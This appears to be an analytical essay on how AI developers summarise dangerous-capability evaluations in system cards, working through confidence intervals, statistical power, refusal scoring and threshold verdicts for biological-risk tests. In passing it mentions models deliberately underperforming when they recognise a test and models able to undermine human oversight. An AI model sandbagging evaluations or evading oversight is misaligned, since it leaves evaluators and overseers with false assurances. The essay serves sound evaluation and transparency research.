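# Selective Reporting of Confident Findings in AI Safety Evaluation Summaries

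## How dangerous-capability results reach the public

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do harm on a very large scale: producing a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. They publish the results in a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), which comes out with the model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. For each kind of danger, the card usually contains a verdict on whether the model has reached a level that calls for stronger protection. Selective reporting here would mean that clear results reach the verdict and the summary while unclear ones are omitted at some stage.

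The developer writes the card and often does most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests, with contributions from outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. The chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattack fill about 55 pages, and most of the rest cover everyday conduct and ordinary abilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that many teams often run and review these tests under intense time pressure, because cards follow commercial release schedules.

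### Frameworks, cards and risk reports

The verdicts in a card refer to the developer's safety framework, a published policy that names the capabilities the company worries about and the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards.

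OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between known and new weapons.

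Both companies define these thresholds by what people could do with the model in the real world. No single test measures that directly, and Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone has to judge what a test score implies about the threshold, and much of the risk of misreporting lies in that judgment or its write-up.

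Anthropic also publishes a third kind of document, the Risk Report. Since February 2026 it has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed and some that it uses only internally. Each report assesses how much risk remains with safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. A system card covers only one new model and whether that model changes the most recent risk assessment, and how, so it can rely on earlier work. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the discussion of catastrophic risk starts from the point that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Readers may therefore need two or three documents to find the full grounds for a verdict.

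Anthropic can revise its earlier safety findings in its regular Risk Reports. In the report of 14 August 2026, it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, valued the transparency these reports add but noted that they largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report both covers models able to automate AI research and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

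### The kinds of test

Many of the numbers in a card come from automated tests, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions and a program or another model marks the answers. One test that OpenAI uses has 322 questions on virology troubleshooting, each followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Such tests are cheap to repeat, so a developer can run them on every new model.

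In an agent task, the model gets tools, a time limit and a goal, and testers score what it produces. Anthropic's June card includes an RNA sequence design task developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, and Dyno scored its work on the same scale as that of 57 human participants.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the most dangerous help they can from a model, rate that help on a rubric, and write down what they saw. Their findings are detailed but hard to summarise. Anthropic's biology reviewers described Mythos 5 as a force-multiplier for expert research, but according to feedback from the same programme, it also favoured over-complicated designs and gave optimistic plans that it had to retract when pressed. Anyone summarising this in one sentence has to decide whether the model's usefulness or its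 flaws matter more.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, on a task relevant to the risk. Such trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, but they are expensive, so the groups tend to be small. In Anthropic's chemical trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers and reserves more resource-intensive "deep dives" for cases that need more evidence. If the automated scores stay below the set cutoffs, its reviewers may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI may therefore never run the deep dive that would have clarified an unclear automated result.

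### One result on its way to publication

One score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an example of how dangerous-capability results reach the public. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset made by the research lab FutureHouse, and rewrote them so that the model had to answer in its own words. Each question presents a common published laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, describes the poor outcome that followed, and asks how to fix the procedure.

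Astra scored 41.36%. Because the model refuses to answer some biology questions, OpenAI also calculated a refusal-adjusted score of 45.37%, which counts every refusal as a success to give a cautious upper estimate of ability.

To interpret Astra's score on ProtocolQA, OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as the indicative threshold. An indicative threshold is a score on a single test that the developer treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's framework requires staff to set it in advance. Astra scored below this threshold on ProtocolQA.

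OpenAI staff compile the scores, with any remarks on how to read them, into an internal Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three other tests for the High level. As a precaution, OpenAI classified the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level without having shown that the model belongs there. The ProtocolQA score was evidence against that classification but did not change the outcome.

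OpenAI opened the card with a seven-point summary of the safety of the launch and published nearly the same text as a separate page, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). None of the seven points mentions the biological tests or the High classification. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and logged changes to it on three later dates that month, including corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had run with a faulty configuration.

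The result loses detail at every stage. The 108 written answers become a percentage, then the word "below", then one of four results behind the verdict, and the overview omits the result entirely. Summaries are meant to leave out detail, and nobody could use a card that printed every answer. But a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell that one of the tests contradicted it.

### Four possible outcomes

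Whether an omitted result matters depends on what readers could have learned from it. For example, a hypothetical test might have 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and an indicative threshold of 50%.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported above | The test worked, and its result points clearly to the model being over the capability threshold | The model scores 71% |
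| Supported below | The test worked, and its result points clearly to the model being under it | The model scores 18% |
| Inconclusive | The test worked, but its result is compatible with either | The model scores 47%, with a margin of error from 40% to 54% |
| Uninformative | The result cannot bear on the threshold, because the test was broken, saturated (too easy to separate strong models), contaminated (the model had met the answers in training) or unfinished | The testers discover the answer key in the training data |

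Inconclusive and uninformative results are easy to confuse. More questions or more runs may settle an inconclusive result, but they won't help with an uninformative one, because the test itself needs to be fixed or replaced. A summary that leaves out either kind of result makes the evidence look clearer than it is.

"Supported" is a weaker claim than "proved", especially for findings of low capability. A low score is evidence against a dangerous capability only to the extent that the testers brought out everything the model could do. OpenAI states in its framework that it treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Ruling out a capability means showing, with a stated degree of confidence, that the model lacks it, which is harder than finding signs of it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in and which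 would rule it out. It is not obvious from the score alone where Astra's 41% on ProtocolQA belongs in the table, because a test of 108 questions leaves a fair margin of error.

### Three forms of selective reporting

People who complain that a card hides its uncertainty may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The developer may omit the result. In the invented case, the 47% appears nowhere in the card. Omission is the most serious form of selective reporting and the hardest to detect, because the card holds no trace of the result. To discover it, a critic needs an earlier card that listed the test or an outside tester who knows what happened. McCaslin and colleagues cite a related practice in which developers report only results from models with safeguards switched on, so readers never learn what the model could do if someone got round them. They also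 cite companies that tried many versions of a model to do well on general benchmarks. They suggest this practice might spread to safety testing, but do not report that it has.

A result may also appear in the body of the card but not in the summary, which readers can check by comparing the two. This happened with the biological results for Astra, but it is a poor example of concealment. The classification missing from the overview was a cautious one, and OpenAI concluded in the card that the model should keep High safeguards in place. A writer short of space could reasonably have thought this wasn't news. Anthropic handled a similar choice differently in June. Its executive summary includes both the judgment that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the warning that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

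Finally, a developer can report a result openly but with more confidence than it supports. In this case, the developer gives the 47% in the card, calls it below the threshold, and concludes that the model lacks the capability. A reader who knows some statistics can catch the mistake if the card also gives the number of questions and the margin of error. The medical literature uses the term "spin" for wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data show.

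### Selective reporting as a hypothesis

Developers do publish uncertainty, sometimes prominently. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model, within a day of reaching that conclusion. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy log in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In the June card, it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Statements like these count against the view that companies systematically bury doubt.

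These statements do not refute the suspicion either, because they cover whole thresholds, and a company can be frank about a threshold while leaving out a particular test. The tone also varies. In 2025, OpenAI reported without qualification that its models o3 and o4-mini "do not reach the High threshold" in any of the three areas it tracked. The results may have warranted that confidence, but readers can't tell from the wording alone.

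Gaps in reporting can also have innocent causes. Developers write quickly, and they withhold some details that could help an attacker. Anthropic also says it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards required at that threshold are already in place, because the answer is then "less load-bearing" for its overall risk assessment. This is sensible risk management, but it means ambiguous results can go unreported without anyone intending to hide them. A case for systematic selection would therefore have to show that inconclusive results are omitted more often than clear ones of similar importance, and that the omissions tend to make the model look safer than it is.

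## What makes a test result inconclusive

A low score is inconclusive when it could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test was too small or too weak to detect it. Readers need to recognise such results to check whether summaries omit them, but system cards seldom label them as inconclusive. Developers usually report that a model scored above or below an indicative threshold, and a score below it can sound reassuring even when it is inconclusive.

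Medical researchers have treated inconclusive trials as negative for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. They argued that such a trial has usually only failed to find evidence of a difference. One of their examples compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation reported with the trial called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. The researchers concluded that the treatments worked equally well, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates.

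Many tests of dangerous capabilities have about as many questions as that trial had patients.

### The interval around a score

The questions on a test are a sample of those the testers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the score, using a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is

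$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. On very small tests the formula can give absurd answers. If a model gets all 15 questions right, the interval has no width at all, as if nobody could doubt that the model is perfect. They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which behaves much better on small tests:

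$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Many researchers don't use intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Astra's refusal-adjusted score on ProtocolQA, the test of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, is inconclusive. The score of 45.37% corresponds to 49 correct answers, and its Wilson interval of 36.3% to 54.8% includes the indicative threshold of 54%. OpenAI correctly reported that Astra scored below the threshold, but the data are also compatible with a true score at or slightly above it. With 48 correct answers, the interval would have ended at 53.8%, just below the threshold. If refusals count as failures instead, the score is 41.36% and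 the interval runs from about 33% to 51%, entirely below the threshold.

### What repeated runs can narrow

A score of 41.36% on 108 questions would mean 44.67 correct answers. OpenAI therefore probably averaged several runs (three would fit), and averaging can make the true interval narrower than the simple calculation suggests. How much narrower depends on where the variation comes from. If the model attempts every question $k$ times, the variance of its average score is roughly

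$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)$$

where $B$ is the variation between questions, because some are harder for the model than others, and $W$ is the model's inconsistency when it meets the same question again. More runs shrink only the second term. A model that always gets the same questions right and the same questions wrong gains nothing from repetition. For ProtocolQA, a cut of less than a tenth in the width of the interval would bring its upper end below 54%, so someone with the results of each run might be able to settle the matter.

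According to ExecutiveGov, a statistical guide that NIST, the US standards agency, published in February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy concerns the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly and still leave generalized accuracy uncertain. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its 322 virology questions, which OpenAI also uses, and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs. An error that small can only describe variation between runs. A claim about the model's skill in virology also has to include the uncertainty from using these 322 questions rather than another 322, which is about 5 points either way.

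The formulas above also assume that the questions are independent. TroubleshootingBench, another of OpenAI's biology tests, has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory protocols. A model that misunderstands a protocol may miss all three. A common correction divides the number of questions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within it. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 156 questions would carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. Astra's raw score of 48.44% would then have an interval of 38% to 59% instead of 41% to 56%. Both intervals lie entirely above the indicative threshold of 36.4%, so the correction would not change the conclusion that Astra exceeds it.

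In other cases readers cannot make the correction. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers cannot work out how often a single response scored as more harmful than the refusal. Even so, the reporting was unusually complete. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful output.

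### The error in the threshold

OpenAI set the 54% threshold for ProtocolQA at the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores, and another 19 scientists would have produced a different threshold. With 19 scores, a 95% interval for the 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score to the best. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 experts. With a group that small, there is a 7% chance that the true 80th percentile for such experts is above the group's best score.

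*Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on reasoning tasks, using 37 questions and five people. One model scored at the 53rd percentile of human performance, with a 95% interval from 0 to the 91st. The small number of people contributed about as much to the width of this interval as the small number of questions, and variation between runs contributed less.

A developer can reasonably use a threshold fixed in advance to trigger further work, wherever the threshold came from. But if the developer presents a score below it as evidence that the model is less able than a strong expert, that claim depends on how well the developer has measured the experts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks for statistically robust human baselines in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, joint guidance from ten governments' bodies,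 including those of the UK, the US and the EU. Baselines can also be uneven. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only some of the questions on a test.

### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect something that is really there. Where the aim is to rule a capability out, it is the probability that the whole interval falls below the threshold when the model's true score is below it. The number of questions needed for 80% power is approximately

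$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{T(1-T)}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T-p}\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the threshold and $p$ is the model's true score. The difference between them appears squared in the denominator, so tests quickly lose power as models approach the threshold.

With a single run of 108 questions and a threshold of 54%, a model whose true score is 40% would get a clear result about 85% of the time. At a true score of 45%, the chance falls to slightly under half, and a developer would need about 240 questions to raise it to 80%. A developer can calculate this before running the test, and so can know in advance that the test will probably be inconclusive if the model is likely to score near the threshold. Uplift trials have the same problem with much smaller samples, and ten participants, as in Anthropic's chemical trial, give very little statistical power.

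Comparing two models is even harder. Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. A widely used suite of 520 prompts had 22.6% power. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Inconclusive results from tests with low statistical power are also worth publishing, because several of them together can be conclusive. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five showed a statistically significant effect. The combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had taken a long time to recognize the benefit because most of the individual trials were not significant. Combining inconclusive capability tests might also give a conclusive result, but only if readers can see all of them.

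### Showing that a capability is absent

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing is there and asks whether the data contradict it. A weak test will seldom contradict anything, so this method rewards poor testing when the developer hopes to find nothing. The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter. The tester chooses a margin $\delta$ around a reference value $\theta_0$ and tries to reject two hypotheses:

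$$H_0^+: \theta \ge \theta_0+\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_0^-: \theta \le \theta_0-\delta$$

If the data reject both, the true value $\theta$ lies within the margin. A non-inferiority test uses only one side. It gets its name from drug trials, where the aim is to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set amount. For a dangerous capability, only the upper side matters. The tester assumes that the model is at or above the threshold $T$, and gives up that assumption only if

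$$\hat\theta + 1.645 \times SE < T$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the score and $SE$ is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error.

ProtocolQA narrowly passes this test. The one-sided 95% upper limit on Astra's refusal-adjusted score is about 53%, just below 54%, but the two-sided 95% interval ends just above 54%. The two-sided interval is stricter because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Either is defensible if the developer chooses it beforehand. When the result depends on that choice, readers need the number as well as the word "below".

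Publishing the bound is one way around the problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin the data support instead of picking a margin and reporting a pass. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivially small effect would have been statistically significant, so a significance test would have been as unhelpful as it is for most capability tests, which have too few trials.

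Equivalence testing also applies when a developer argues that a new model is no more capable than one it has already assessed, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. Such claims need very large tests. If two models both have a true score of 50% and answer separate sets of questions, showing with 80% power that one is no more than two points better than the other would take about 7,700 questions for each model. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number, because differences in difficulty cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out an audit rule for similar claims, in which developers say that a compressed model performs as well as the original. If the test had fewer questions than an equivalence test with a two-point margin requires, the auditor labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", though the claim may still be true.

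### When a model never succeeds

Some tests produce no successes at all. A model may fail every attempt at an agent task, or give no harmful answer to any of several hundred prompts. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

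In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication, and advised using it for samples of more than 30 cases. If all 100 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. If all eight attempts fail, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 31%, and at that rate someone who could try three times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

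A clean result is more likely to mislead when the harm is rare. Kaur calculated that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would still get through a 520-prompt test with no harmful answers 59% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the rate were one in ten thousand. Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. For a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts, 299 prompts are enough, and a clean result from 520 is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful answer would be of danger.

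These sums count only independent attempts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt. Counting the messages separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### Counting refusals

On the tacit-knowledge test, the way OpenAI counts refusals matters more than sampling error. OpenAI built the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions that people without hands-on experience or contacts in the field would struggle to answer. The indicative threshold is 80%, the score from choosing the most common expert answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60), or 90.00% (54 of 60) with refusals counted as successes. The difference implies 16 refusals, including partial answers that held something back for safety.

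Counting refusals as failures gives an interval of 51% to 74%, clearly below the threshold. Counting them as successes gives 80% to 95%, almost entirely above it. Excluding them leaves 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, with an interval of 73% to 94%, which includes the threshold.

All three methods of scoring refusals have weaknesses. Treating refusals as failures measures the model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge, so the score understates what the model can do for anyone who gets round the safeguards. Excluding refusals is fair only if the refused questions are no harder or easier than the rest. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, beat GPT-5.5 on one test by this method after refusing more than 90% of the questions. Treating refusals as successes is the cautious choice for ruling a capability out, because the model's true score can hardly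 be higher. But a high score by this method is weak evidence that the model has the capability, since it might have answered many of the 16 questions wrongly.

The adjustment can also create an apparent trend. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

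Deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgment. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often declined an agent task and then did part of it anyway. On one task, the model included a refusal in every run and still earned credit. Refusals were so common across the agent tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few runs without them.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer without refusing. OpenAI reports results from such a version for its Critical-level biology tests but relied on the adjustment for the four High-level tests.

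### What no interval captures

All the calculations so far depend on the score being a fair sample of what the model can do. Several problems can make the sample unfair, and adding more questions does not fix any of them.

The most important reason a low score may be inconclusive is weak elicitation, when testers fail to find the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI treats its results in the Astra card as a lower bound for this reason, and says that further training, longer runs or different tools could reveal more. So even an interval wholly below the threshold shows only that the model fell short under the conditions of the test. The International Network warns in its guidance that a model can also score low because the prompts suit it badly, and that testers can overestimate a model if they tune their methods too closely to a particular test.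 A model may also underperform deliberately when it recognises that it is being tested.

Kaur suggests checking elicitation with a positive control, which means applying the same procedure to a model already known to have the capability. Suppose a red-teaming method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and five failures are weaker evidence than a single failure of the better method. Kaur says that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them.

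Saturation makes high scores less informative. OpenAI believes that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated or close to it, and is considering retiring them. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that saturation means the best models' scores bunch together, which can happen well below 100%, so TroubleshootingBench could be saturated even at a raw score of 48%. They cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

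Contamination also inflates scores, because a model that saw the answers in training may be remembering them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, and OpenAI thinks the score may be too high for this reason. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than the previous model, which suggests memory did not explain the whole result.

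Finally, the task may be a poor proxy for the harm, in which case even an accurately measured score can overstate or understate the risk. OpenAI chose its four High-level biology tests on the hypothesis that practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. But answering written questions about laboratory work differs from guiding a novice through it, and the novice may face other obstacles. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies with people in laboratories may change its conclusion. The International Network warns more generally that automated testing draws testers towards tasks that a machine can easily mark.

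### A rule for sorting results

These considerations suggest a procedure for assigning a result to one of the four outcomes in the previous section:

1. **Check whether the test was valid for this result.** Contamination can explain a high score but not a low one, and weak elicitation can explain a low score but not a high one. An unfinished test, or one with no credible link to the capability, supports neither conclusion. If a known flaw could account for the result, it is *uninformative*.
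2. **Calculate the interval.** Use a method suited to small samples and allow for grouped questions. If the model refused some questions, calculate one interval with refusals as failures and another with refusals as successes, then keep the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.
3. **Compare the interval with the indicative threshold.** If all of it lies above, the result is *supported above*. If all of it lies below, the result is *supported below*. If it includes the threshold, the result is *inconclusive*.

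The usual 95% level is a convention, and a developer could justify a different one by how much harm a mistake would do. In Kaur's framework, if releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. The developer should choose the level before seeing the score, for the reason ProtocolQA illustrates.

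Applied to Astra's four High-level biology tests, with simple Wilson intervals that ignore grouping and repeated runs, the rule gives these results:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Combined interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 50–68% | Supported above |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 33–55% | Inconclusive |
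| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 51–95% | Inconclusive, or uninformative if saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 41–71% | Supported above, or uninformative if saturated |

OpenAI summarised the same results as three of the four tests being above their indicative thresholds, and noted that two of those three may be saturated. This is accurate by OpenAI's method of counting. By the stricter rule, only the virology result is clearly above its threshold, and none of the four is clearly below.

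## How mixed evidence becomes a verdict on a threshold

A developer has to decide yes or no on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, using scores, ratings and trial results that may conflict. When the evidence does not settle the question, the answer depends on the developer's default assumption. Inconclusive results lead to stronger safeguards if the developer treats the model as dangerous until it can rule the capability out, but they change nothing if it treats the model as below the threshold until tests show otherwise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use both defaults, for different thresholds.

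### The three companies' rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit procedure. It calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and gives each one an alert threshold, a lower bar that should warn staff before a later version of the model could reach the level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the level and prepare a response. If they find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, they can move the alert threshold.

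Because of this buffer, an ambiguous early result leads to more investigation. The next step is less cautious, because Google deems the risk acceptable if the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels. The framework has rules for models that have reached a level and for models that have not, but no separate rule for inconclusive assessments. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

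In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. One of them concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Ambiguous evidence is therefore enough to place a model at this level.

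OpenAI compares each biology score with an indicative threshold, but the Astra card gives no rule for how many scores must exceed it. At the High level, three of Astra's four scores did, and OpenAI treated the model as High. Readers cannot tell whether two would have been enough. At the Critical level, Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

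Low scores can support that conclusion even though the four tests cover only part of the threat. OpenAI assumes that anyone developing a new biological threat must overcome several obstacles, including finding a workable idea and designing the pathogen. The tests concern design, and if a model cannot help with that, its other abilities matter less. But this reasoning holds only if the tests measure design skill fairly and the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI says three of the four thresholds are difficult to set, and it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to choose them.

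Where a company sets its threshold can decide the result. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use a test from Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts how well modified versions of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model of protein sequences. OpenAI set its threshold at 0.600, about twice ESM-2's score of 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, which is below OpenAI's threshold but far above ESM-2's score. The companies' scores are not comparable because their versions of the test use different data and scoring, but Astra would have passed a threshold like Anthropic's.

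Anthropic has no formula for combining results. Its specialists write up the evidence from automated tests, trials, red-teaming and outside assessments, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has focused less on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk. The cards still give a verdict on each threshold, and the burden of proof varies. For CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote in June that it would classify Mythos 5 as over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It did not apply this default to CB-2, the threshold for new weapons.

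### The evidence on Mythos 5 and new weapons

A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. It must enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole project, from design to use, without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic lists three main pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 has this ability. In an exercise on crop disease, teams of general biologists using the model did better overall than teams with specialists. In Dyno's virus-assembly test, Mythos 5 had the highest median score under all five conditions and stayed accurate when given potentially misleading training data, which had made earlier models worse. Expert red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

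However, reviewers found that the model rarely produced ideas they considered new and that it showed poor strategic judgment. It sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. These are serious objections to a CB-2 finding, because a team hires a leading specialist largely for ideas and judgment. Several groups of testers, including an outside panel from the consultancy Deloitte, independently reported similar weaknesses.

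Anthropic's other reasons are weaker evidence about this model. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, and it lists this among the limitations that count against CB-2. But without a test, we don't know whether the designs would work. Under the default Anthropic uses for CB-1, the same lack of testing would have been a reason to classify the model as over the threshold.

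Anthropic also argues that AI systems tend to do less well in real work than in well-defined tests, and that getting good science out of a model still takes expertise. It knows the first effect best from software engineering and believes that it extends to biology. This is reasonable, but it would be a reason to discount good results from any model, however well the model did in a short exercise. A developer that relies on this argument should explain how much it discounts such results, or what evidence would lead it to stop.

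The automated tests alone could not have led to a CB-2 finding. Anthropic describes both of its tests for new weapons as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the capability. Mythos 5 exceeded Anthropic's first benchmark on the RNA design task, the 75th percentile of human participants, and its benchmark on the virus-assembly test. High scores on such tests remove a reason to think a model is below the threshold, but they do not show that it is above it. The decision therefore depended on the exercises with people. Anthropic gives no benchmark for those in the card, so readers cannot tell what result would have led it to conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

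### How much the team exercise can show

Anthropic calls the crop-disease exercise its strongest single signal of CB-2 capability. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant disease specialist, and two of these specialists were world-leading experts. The other three pairs included a general microbiologist. Independent experts rated the plans from two of the three generalist pairs above all three specialist plans on both scientific quality and feasibility.

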